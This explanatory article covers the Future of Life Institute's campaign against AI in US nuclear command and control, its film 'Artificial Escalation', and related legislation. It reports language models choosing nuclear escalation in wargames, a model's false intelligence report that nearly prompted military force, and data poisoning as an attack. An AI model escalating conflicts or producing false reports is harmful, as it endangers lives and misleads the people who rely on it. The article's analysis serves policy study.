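# The Future of Life Institute's campaign against AI in nuclear command and control

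## Nuclear command and control, and why FLI took it up

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Since 2023 it has argued that governments should keep artificial intelligence out of the critical functions of nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. NC3 covers the sensors, networks, procedures and people that a state relies on to detect an attack, decide on a response and send launch orders.

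Most of what outsiders know about NC3 concerns the United States. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that the systems remain opaque and vary considerably between nuclear-armed states. In China, for instance, NC3 refers mainly to software for command systems, while the US definition includes the infrastructure for planning, decisions and managing forces. The US system controls more than 3,700 nuclear weapons through over 200 separate programmes, according to *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025). It must meet what specialists call the "always/never" requirement, that the weapons always work when the President orders their use and never work without that order.

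### From a warning to a launch

In *On the Precipice*, Peter Hays (2026), a former space policy adviser at the Pentagon, traces the US system through an imagined Russian first strike. In his scenario, the first firm sign of an attack would probably come from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rising missile. US practice calls for confirmation from an independent kind of sensor, such as ground radar, although Hays thinks the satellite signal alone might be enough to wake the President.

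AI can help at this stage by sorting real launches from noise. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Software could also compare a heat signature with those of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Agahi considers detecting broken sensors especially valuable because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

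Officers then have to work out what the signal means. They may have 15 to 30 minutes if the missile is intercontinental, but only a few if it comes from a nearby submarine. In that time they hold a series of scripted conferences, first to assess the warning data and then, if the evidence grows stronger, to confirm the attack and bring in the President. In 1979 a training-tape error at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, led to a threat assessment conference, but the officers did not escalate it to a missile attack conference. AI could merge satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture for such a meeting. Agahi cautions that detecting a launch is a different task from knowing whether it is a threat. That judgement depends on political and military context that the software may not have.

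The next stage is advice. Planners keep a library of prepared strike options, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, can adapt them to the crisis. A decision-support system would be used at this stage. This is software that analyses information and offers assessments or options to a human who decides. It might simulate how an adversary would react to each option, or suggest one that nobody had considered. Its screen design could also matter. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists contrasts a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected".

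The President alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with the "football", a briefcase that holds war plans and communications equipment, and the President proves their identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". Short of making the decision itself, AI could affect this step by changing how much time the President has. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make the warning clearer sooner, leaving time for a longer discussion among more people. Some experts at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop feared that rapid analysis would instead encourage leaders to decide rapidly. This disagreement seems unresolved. The Federation also points out that changes in doctrine might give leaders the same extra time at less risk, and that the case for AI hasn't been tested against such alternatives.

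If the President orders a strike, the Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code. The message goes out over several channels at once. One is very-low-frequency radio, which aircraft transmit from long trailing antennas and which can reach submerged submarines. The crews who receive the message check it against sealed codes they already hold. AI could help verify the sender or route the message around jamming and cyberattacks. Hays rates automatic rerouting as a medium risk because it might accidentally leave a key decision-maker out of the conversation.

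Two operators must each confirm a launch order and act on it. Most US weapons also carry electronic locks, called permissive action links, that open only to an authenticated code. The designers meant these locks to slow the process down. AI might monitor for tampering, but software that streamlined the last step would remove a deliberate delay. The delay matters because nobody can disable an intercontinental missile after launch, whereas a commander can recall a bomber.

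### Which uses worry people

"AI in NC3" can mean software that predicts when an antenna will fail or software that fires missiles, and few people hold the same opinion of both. Almost no one worries about using AI for maintenance, which participants in the Federation's workshop thought carried little risk and might make the arsenal safer. They also considered early warning a lower-stakes use, as long as it relied on older kinds of AI. They were more concerned about generative AI, the type used in chatbots to produce new text or images.

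Automated launch is the other extreme. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, took up the question in 2021. Its *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* advises states to avoid automated retaliation altogether. Hays puts any AI-directed strike without human authorisation in the highest of three risk classes. But the Federation of American Scientists cites US analysts who want to hand some nuclear decisions to automated systems.

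The main disagreement is over decision support. NTI considered it relatively low in risk and probably stabilising, though in need of more research. The Federation's participants placed it among the higher-risk uses, along with war planning and targeting. Hays takes a position between them, rating software that ranks information for a command centre as a medium risk and advice that leaders treat as authoritative in a fast-moving crisis as a high one. Timing may explain part of the gap, since NTI's paper came out before ChatGPT and an analyst in 2021 may well have pictured a more modest tool. But the world has also had very few nuclear crises, so, as Su and colleagues point out, developers have little real data with which to train or check a system that gives advice about one, a problem that better software would not obviously remove.

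### What is in use today

Nuclear command and control has involved automation from the start. In the 1950s the US air defence network SAGE used large computers to process radar data, and by the 1970s US satellites used automated recognition to pick out missile plumes from the background. Hays treats these systems as ancestors of present-day AI, though very different in speed and scope.

The most useful public account of current use comes from a Federation of American Scientists workshop, paid for by FLI, which brought together 30 people from government, research institutes and elsewhere. According to the workshop summary, the United States uses "classic" AI, meaning software that follows rules written by programmers, at several points in its nuclear forces, for example to combine data from several command centres for early warning. The summary adds that the country is probably exploring machine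 learning, in which software finds patterns in data itself, and that it is unclear whether anyone is considering generative AI. The session was unclassified, so the participants may have missed a good deal. The summary also uses "AI" loosely, whereas a background paper printed with it reserves the word, in the context of NC3, mainly for machine learning. There is less evidence of current use under that narrower meaning, though the same paper mentions years of "narrow AI tools" in signals intelligence and early warning.

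Further use of AI is limited partly because much of the US equipment is too old to run modern AI, and the modernisation programme is still at a fairly early stage. In November 2026, Agahi described existing early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

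Senior officers want more AI in nuclear command and control. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in October 2024 that advanced AI would give "decision advantage" and strengthen deterrence, but stressed that a human should still decide, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*. His successor, Adm. Richard Correll, has kept up the push. He told STRATCOM's annual symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while modernising NC3, Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* reported. In remarks covered by GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll admitted that the country was "not where we need to be yet" on new technology generally, and said that AI would not replace humans for key decisions.

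Even less is public about other countries. Su and colleagues describe China's growing network of early-warning radars and satellites, but find no direct link between AI and efforts by China or others to develop the ability to launch on warning, before incoming warheads land.

### In the loop, and in control

The formal US safeguard dates from the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy. The review commits the US to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a President's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule beyond the decision itself to the steps before it.

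The rule survived the change of government in January 2025. Hays quotes Cotton repeating it to the Senate that March, under President Trump, along with a statement that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. Correll's later assurance about "key decisions" is looser, at least as reported, and does not obviously cover the steps that inform those decisions. One phrase from a speech is weak evidence of a change in policy, but Cotton's March 2025 statement remains the firmest public restatement of the rule.

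Having a human in the loop means only that a person must take part before a system carries out an action. Suppose an officer has four minutes to confirm a warning. The screen shows "attack: 97 per cent" and a button. The officer cannot see the radar returns behind the figure, has never known the software to be wrong, and has often been warned about the consequences of responding late. The officer presses the button. This satisfies the rule because a person took part, but the judgement came from the software.

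Many experts therefore prefer a stricter standard, meaningful human control, under which people understand and decide the target, time and manner of use rather than merely approve a machine's output. But governments have not agreed on what either phrase requires in practice. Su and colleagues found that each country understands human control differently, and that states have yet to define which specific actions must stay under human oversight. In the United States, the Federation's participants knew of no official guidance or metrics for judging a proposed use of AI in NC3.

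The officer in the example shows automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, focused on this bias in a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' workshop. His main case is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty on 26 September 1983 when the Oko early-warning system reported several US missiles on their way. Petrov correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and did not report an attack. Aguirre argues that deciding the machine is wrong is hard and rare, and may become much harder with AI. A single incident cannot establish that it is rare, and in this one the human check worked. Aguirre also concedes that the bias can run the other way, so that operators ignore analysis that would have helped them. The argument about time is stronger, because with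 a missile minutes away, an officer of any temperament is unlikely to have a chance to check an AI system's conclusion independently.

### The Future of Life Institute before 2023

The physicist Max Tegmark founded FLI in 2014 with Aguirre and three others. It lobbies in Washington and Brussels and at the United Nations. FLI's *Policy and Research* gives its aim as better governance of AI and of the areas where AI meets biological, nuclear and cyber risk. Its early work on AI included the 2017 Asilomar principles, which thousands of researchers and industry figures signed, and two short films against autonomous weapons.

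FLI's nuclear work began as a separate effort. In 2017 it gave its $50,000 Future of Life Award in honour of Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who refused to approve a nuclear launch from a submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis. In August 2022 the award went to the people who discovered and publicised nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause.

That autumn, amid talk of nuclear strikes in the war in Ukraine, FLI published an open letter against reckless nuclear escalation. According to Future of Life Institute's *FLI October 2022 Newsletter* (2022), the letter was meant to stop nuclear threats from becoming normal and to bring back into public debate ways of de-escalating that do not give in to blackmail. FLI was also inviting researchers to apply for at least $3 million in grants, typically $100,000 to $500,000 each, to improve forecasts of what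 a nuclear war would do. The suggested topics included how nuclear weapons might come into use, urban fires and climate modelling. AI was not among them, and the newsletter's items on AI, mostly about European regulation, did not concern nuclear weapons.

FLI became much better known in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter set off a worldwide argument about how fast AI should advance. In July FLI brought together its concerns about AI and nuclear weapons, releasing "Artificial Escalation", a short film about AI in nuclear command, and arguing for keeping AI out of NC3's critical functions.

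## The film "Artificial Escalation" and its argument

FLI released the short film *Artificial Escalation* on 17 July 2023, the day before the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI. Its producer was Space Film & VFX, the studio that had made FLI's second film against autonomous weapons. In the story, set in 2032, the United States and China are still rivals, and both have built AI into their nuclear command systems, hoping to give commanders better intelligence and more time. Then a crisis involving Taiwan breaks out. According to FLI's web page for the film, American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders find that events move much faster under the new software. They barely have time to understand the crisis, let alone contain it, and it ends in catastrophe.

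The film's reach is hard to judge because FLI's pages about it give no viewing figures. FLI advertised more than 70 million views for "Slaughterbots", its first film on autonomous weapons, in *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021). "Artificial Escalation" did get some press attention. TIME asked Tegmark about it in an email interview.

### FLI's reasons

Aguirre, Tegmark and their FLI colleague Emilia Javorsky explained the thinking behind the film in a companion article, "Artificial Escalation", in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In the article and on the web page, FLI gives six main reasons for keeping AI out of NC3's critical functions.

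One concern is that AI could speed up a war until commanders have only a moment to think. FLI expects people under that pressure to trust a computer's reading more and question it less. Yet the states in the film adopt AI to gain time, which is also Hays's case for it. FLI and Hays could both be right, since a faster warning gives one side extra minutes, but those minutes may disappear if its rival speeds up too.

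FLI also worries about how rival systems will interact. A military may want its software to be hard for an opponent to predict, and each side can test only its own, so even careful testing can't show how the two will behave together. The shortage of real training data that Su and colleagues noted makes this worse, because developers have to rely on simulated nuclear conflicts built on guesses about what the adversary can do.

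Two of the reasons have less to do with AI in NC3. Aguirre and his co-authors warn of hacking, of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from, and of failures that spread through a network. A modern network without AI would share much of that weakness. They also fear disinformation, but a fake video can reach a president even if the warning system contains no AI. Their better point here is that rivals have historically kept some trustworthy channels open even while spreading propaganda, and that these channels may weaken as machines replace personal contact.

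The last reason, deference to machines, connects the others. Officers could reject a recommendation, but to do so with confidence they would need to understand how the software reached it. The article notes that even the designers of today's AI don't understand how it works. The film's characters take part in decisions and still lose control of them, which Aguirre and his co-authors consider the most realistic way for humans to lose control of AI.

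### How the loop would run

Strategists call it inadvertent escalation when a conflict becomes more severe without either side intending it. FLI uses "artificial escalation" for a version in which rival AI systems react to each other's outputs in a feedback loop. For example, two hypothetical states, A and B, are in a crisis. Both use decision-support software, and a human on each side approves every step.

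1. Two warships collide at night near a disputed island. A's software puts the chance that B did it on purpose at 20 per cent and recommends sending submarines to sea as a precaution. A commander agrees.
2. B's satellites pick up the submarines leaving port. In the simulated wars that B used for training, this usually came before an attack. B's software raises its estimate of an attack to 35 per cent, and B's commanders accept its advice to move mobile missiles out of their bases.
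3. A's software registers the missiles moving, goes up to 55 per cent and recommends jamming the satellites that track A's submarines.
4. B loses part of its picture. Its software treats the missing data as a sign of attack, goes up to 75 per cent and recommends preparing the missiles for launch.
5. A's software now gives 90 per cent and recommends destroying the missiles while they are still on the ground. A's leader has a few minutes. A video of B's president declaring war is spreading online, and nobody can say whether it is real.

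Nobody learned anything new about the collision after the first step. Each later rise in the estimates came from the other side's reply, so A's software was counting replies that A had caused as evidence of B's intentions.

Such a loop grows or dies out depending on how strongly each side responds. Suppose each state answers any rise in the other's alert level with a rise 1.2 times as large. One full round then multiplies the original disturbance by 1.44 (1.2 × 1.2), and ten rounds multiply it by about 38. If each response is only 0.9 times as large, ten rounds shrink the disturbance to about an eighth. Human governments can overreact too, so the loop can grow without AI. But software could make that more likely by strengthening the responses. Even if the responses stayed the same strength, software could fit ten rounds into an hour instead of a fortnight, before diplomats had time to intervene.

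### The flash crash

Aguirre and his co-authors cite the stock-market "flash crash" as a real precedent, writing that trading algorithms "wiped trillions of dollars off the stock exchange in under an hour". On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a US fund used an automated program to sell a very large batch of stock-index futures, contracts that follow the value of the market. High-speed trading programs bought these and quickly resold them to one another, and prices fell faster. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent on the day, with much of the drop coming within minutes. The usual estimate of the temporary loss is about one trillion dollars, not several.

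Another automatic rule helped to stop the fall. The Chicago exchange's software halted trading in the futures for five seconds, and then buyers came back and prices steadied. The market regained most of its sudden loss within about half an hour, and the Dow closed roughly 3 per cent down. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

The crash is good evidence that automated systems can push each other very quickly to a result nobody wanted, but it is a poorer guide to how a nuclear crisis would end. Low prices attract buyers, one exchange could pause all the programs trading there, and officials could undo the worst of the damage. Two hostile states have no shared institution that could pause their systems, and nobody can undo a nuclear strike. However, fear of being destroyed restrains leaders in a way that has no real equivalent among traders. The comparison also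 supports creating a similar pause for nuclear systems, perhaps as a delay that both states agree on in advance, though the article doesn't draw that conclusion.

### What the 95 per cent figure measures

In early March 2026, FLI pointed to newer evidence in its newsletter *DoW vs. Anthropic*. It wrote that King's College London had run war games with AI systems and that "in 95% of scenarios they chose to deploy nuclear weapons". The study is Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

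Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players declared an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match it, without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The more aggressive move generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. When a player chose a nuclear option, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would make the move one to three steps more severe, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended.

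Each option had a score hidden from the models. Payne counted a game as involving nuclear use if a player reached 450, the score for a tactical strike on a military target. Of the 21 games, 20 (95 per cent) met that threshold.

FLI's figure appears in the paper, but FLI's wording is too strong. The 95 per cent covers games in which at least one player crossed the 450 line. Claude crossed it in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Two of the options above the line are threats against cities, so a player could cross it without firing anything. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games and could have carried some players across, so FLI's word "chose" is doubtful in an unknown number of cases. Elsewhere Payne uses the same 95 per cent for games in which both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, and describes actual use as less common.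 All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two by making GPT-5.2's moves more severe.

The newsletter added that no model chose full de-escalation or surrender. No model picked any of the eight options involving a concession, but on 45 occasions, about 7 per cent of all moves, a model chose to return all its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which many people would call de-escalation.

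In some scenarios, a model that uses nuclear weapons is also partly doing what its instructions suggest. In one, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered" because defeat would destroy their regime.

Other results in the study bear more directly on FLI's argument. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which is consistent with a self-reinforcing cycle of escalation. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the accompanying scenarios. Still, a military that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have underestimated how often it crosses that threshold under other conditions.

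### Other wargames, and a disagreement

Earlier tests found escalation but much less nuclear use. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Schneider, Juan-Pablo Rivera and four others, placed five off-the-shelf models in a simulated international conflict. All five escalated in some form, often unpredictably, and tended to fall into arms races, but they used nuclear weapons only in rare cases. Payne also cites an experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Futurism quoted Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, as saying it was almost as if AI "understands escalation, but not de-escalation".

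League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a bitter border dispute. The players avoided war, though with some demonstrations of nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. The players started using nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

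This result suggests that escalation comes from the goal a game sets, not from the model. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead blame training data, because strategic writing covers threats and deterrence much more than calming a crisis. League and Dawson admit that a few runs of three cases can't settle the matter. They also let their players write their own moves, whereas Payne's picked from a menu, and they don't know which difference affected the results. Their explanation would be only mildly reassuring, since a state that put AI into its nuclear command would presumably give it an objective, and a likely one is to protect the state and prevail.

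Some researchers doubt that such games should guide policy at all. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) argues that a model able to imitate human decisions would still fail to capture how weird people are. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) opposes using these games to inform doctrine or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit, but approves of them as stress tests. Payne's results also seem best read as a stress test, because they reveal ways in which a model can fail but provide little evidence of how often a real crisis would go wrong.

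These simulations also differ from the film because the models in them are the leaders, while FLI's story concerns people who take advice from software. A game between two models therefore cannot measure how much people defer to that advice.

The most relevant recent real case occurred during the war with Iran in spring 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military, which quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that people were supervising the software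 the whole time.

CNN relied on unnamed sources, and the incident did not involve nuclear command. No Chinese system responded, so the incident offers no support for the feedback loop. But it does support FLI's argument about deference, because people missed the error despite having far longer than four minutes to catch it. It also fits the warning in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) that present-day AI could cause a war by amplifying human blind spots and flooding leaders with information.

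### Would any government hand over the decision?

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that this whole field, including work FLI has funded, is focused on the wrong problem. It argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a launch, because opponents could manipulate its inputs and there is no data from which it could learn to fight a nuclear war. FLI also cites this lack of data, but as a danger rather than as a reason nobody would trust such a system. US law and a 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi are also obstacles to giving a machine that decision.

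The commentator's political argument is that leaders rarely lack confidence in their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian rulers would be the least willing, and in China the authority to launch belongs to one man. Armed forces also have little need for AI in nuclear decisions, because it is useful for finding small moving targets, whereas nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance. The commentator cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

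The commentator thinks the real dangers are arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that leave people less time to decide. Hypersonic gliders, for example, can manoeuvre around sensors and might leave less than ten minutes.

Much of this is compatible with the film, in which humans remain formally in charge. The commentator also shares FLI's concern about rival military AIs meeting for the first time in a real crisis. In a Lawfare podcast, a speaker who had talked to several former heads of STRATCOM said they all insisted on a human in the loop, and added that this "isn't really the issue". The main disagreement is about AI advice. The commentator holds that leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgement. FLI is concerned about an earlier stage, when software selects and labels the evidence. This helps to form a leader's judgement, so the leader may never notice a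 conflict between that judgement and the machine's advice.

Some evidence also counts against the claim that nobody would delegate a launch. Schneider has run wargames with human players in which an enemy acquires a cyberweapon that may cut the president off from the nuclear forces. Andersen (2023) reports in *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an article for The Atlantic, that some players gave launch authority to officers at the missile sites. Schneider told Andersen that in many games, players who feared a total breakdown of command wanted to automate the launch completely. The article gives no count, and players in a game don't face voters or generals. But the political argument leaves out their motive, which was to preserve a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, when they expected to lose control of the decision anyway.

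The Soviet Union acted on a similar fear when it built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", so that it could retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* mentions Perimeter as an early case of the problem. By most accounts a small crew still had to approve the launch, so the system was not fully automated. An essay in War on the Rocks warns that a country like Russia could go further and automate the use of nuclear weapons.

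Official statements, by contrast, mostly favour human control. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement on a launch. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control. But governments made those promises in peacetime. The hypersonic weapons that worry the AI Frontiers commentator would strengthen the motive that Schneider's players had for breaking such promises.

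## What FLI asks of governments and what they have adopted

FLI wants to stop machines from deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, which most nuclear-armed states already say they oppose. It also wants rules for the steps before that decision, where governments have promised much less. In its main papers from 2023 to 2025, it does not ask for a complete ban on AI in nuclear command.

### FLI's papers

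The earliest, the Future of Life Institute's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, came out in July 2023 with the film. The paper reviews other people's research, and FLI states in a note at the front that it does not reflect FLI's own policy positions. The options it lists include bans on fully autonomous systems and automatic retaliation, strict rules for AI in early warning and decision support, pledges never to use nuclear weapons first, and lower alert levels for missiles. FLI also cites NTI's finding that some uses of AI may be stabilising, especially in communications, but stresses that NTI found most uses uncertain or destabilising.

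That November, FLI set out its own position in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023), which makes six recommendations to the US government. The main one is to prohibit AI in the riskiest military decisions or restrict it very tightly. Humans would have meaningful control over each step of a nuclear decision and would understand the criteria behind any software used in NC3. Chaudhry and Klein want the law to set the same standard of control for every potentially lethal conventional weapon, because a conventional war can turn nuclear. They also recommend tougher testing before the military buys AI, US leadership on international standards, and research funding. Some of the funding would go towards decision-support systems that people can understand, so they evidently expect the military to use such systems.

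Their remaining recommendation, that the United States "renounce first strikes", has little to do with AI. They explain this as a promise never to start a nuclear conflict, which strategists usually call no first use. Successive US governments have declined to adopt it. It might calm a crisis between two AI-assisted militaries, but it would also change what the United States promises its allies, so a legislator who agreed with FLI about AI could easily reject it.

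In June 2024, FLI asked Congress to keep nuclear launch systems separate from CJADC2 (Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control), a Pentagon project to link the sensors and forces of every US service, and of allies, in one network that uses AI. The request appears in *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), FLI's response to a Senate plan for AI policy that encouraged work on CJADC2. FLI says that nuclear launch systems are currently air-gapped, meaning they have no network connection to other systems, and that this keeps the launch decision in human hands and protects it from weaknesses elsewhere in the network.

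An air gap around the launch system does protect against hacking, but FLI's claim about human control fits poorly with its own escalation argument. The air gap would not stop a leader from ordering a launch because software elsewhere had misread a crisis.

FLI made another request in the same paper that might have more effect. It asked Congress to keep any AI system out of defence operations unless it is 99.999 per cent accurate, a standard it took from Craig Martell, a former head of AI at the Pentagon. That allows one error in 100,000. To be 95 per cent confident that a system met the standard, testers would need about 300,000 realistic cases without a mistake. They might manage that for software that recognises vehicles in photographs, but not for advice in a nuclear crisis, because there have been only a handful of such crises. Strictly applied, the standard would keep AI advice out of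 nuclear command without a ban.

### From a funding ban to a statement of policy

In April 2023, before the film came out, Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House introduced a narrower measure, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). It would have barred the government from spending money to use an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control, either to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for one.

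The bill defined meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets, and of the time, location and manner of use. It didn't define what counts as control, so the officer with four minutes and a button might meet the definition. FLI's primer, published three months later, has almost the same list but adds that people must be central to these choices and not merely oversee an AI system.

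The ban was also narrow. The bill adopted the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which excludes software that advises a president. The bill would have changed nothing in the earlier example of the two warships, where a human approved every step. It also banned only the use of such a system, so on a literal reading the Pentagon could still have built one.

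The House bill attracted 25 cosponsors, five of them Republicans. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists no action on the bill after its introduction on 26 April. The bill died when that Congress ended.

A similar ban got further in 2024, when the House approved it as Section 1627 of its version of the fiscal 2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence policy law. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, supported the ban. But the compromise between the House and Senate contained a much weaker provision, Section 1638, which became law in December 2024.

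The first part of Section 1638 gives Congress's opinion that AI could strengthen early warning, communications and planning, provided the military takes care not to expose its most important weapons to new risks. The second part makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

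The FY2025 NDAA provision neither bans spending nor defines human control. Its wording about human action covers carrying out a president's decision, but not making that decision or gathering the evidence for it. In that respect it is narrower than the 2022 policy, which includes actions that inform the decision. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* presents the provision as ensuring human control, which overstates what the text does. The provision does put a principle into law, and according to Encode, no earlier law addressed AI in nuclear weapons.

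### How much of this was FLI's doing?

Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, claims to have led the coalition behind Section 1638. Encode mentions former defence officials, AI safety researchers and "prominent civil society organizations" but does not name FLI. Markey and the other sponsors of the 2023 bill do not name FLI in the release announcing it either. They cite the 2022 policy and a recommendation from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created.

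FLI's film appeared almost three months after the 2023 bill, so it cannot have prompted the bill. If either text took its definition of meaningful human control from the other, FLI took it from the bill. Chaudhry and Klein ask for laws on human control without naming a bill. FLI may have lobbied privately for Section 1627 or helped make the subject familiar in Congress, but its papers show only that it wanted something stronger than what passed.

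### The fiscal 2027 bill

In 2026 the launch ban returned as part of a wider argument about military AI, after a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on the military's use of Anthropic's models. In March Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that, according to her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act*, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, to carry out domestic mass surveillance, or to kill without human involvement. Slotkin does not oppose military AI in general, and the same summary urges the armed forces to adopt it faster.

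Senator Kirsten Gillibrand followed in June with a bill that also covered nuclear targeting. Senior Pentagon officials would have to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI, including nuclear ones, and notify Congress, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. The bill is closer to FLI's position because it would cover some uses of AI well before a launch order.

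The Senate Armed Services Committee chose the narrower ban in its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, finished on 10 June. The draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but it leaves out Gillibrand's ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Most of the draft's AI language came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it.

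Other parts of the draft partly match what FLI requested in 2024. FLI asked Congress to write the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons into law and to replace its standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", with meaningful human control. The committee would write the review process into law but keep the existing phrase. It tries to give the phrase some content by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and switch to manual control, and that the system keep records of how it chose its targets. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses, which could in time supply some of the evidence on military AI that researchers now lack.

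The same draft goes against FLI's wishes on nuclear weapons themselves. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) notes that the draft reinforces an existing ban on lowering the alert level of US land-based missiles, a step that FLI's primer lists as an option. The draft also authorises two new kinds of shorter-range nuclear weapon. The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9, with Slotkin and Gillibrand voting against it.

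Progress since then has been slow for reasons unrelated to AI. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July over the war with Iran, and the House passed its own by 216 to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The bill was still not law on 3 December, when the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step to combine it with a measure to keep the government open after 11 December. He told reporters that the text of a deal might come out that weekend (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). It was not yet publicly known whether the launch ban had survived the negotiations, the stage at which the 2024 ban disappeared.

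### What would a ban add?

Nobody in the US government is publicly asking to let AI launch nuclear weapons, and official policy already requires a human in the loop. A ban could therefore look symbolic. The sponsors of the 2023 bill partly conceded this by describing it as writing existing policy into law.

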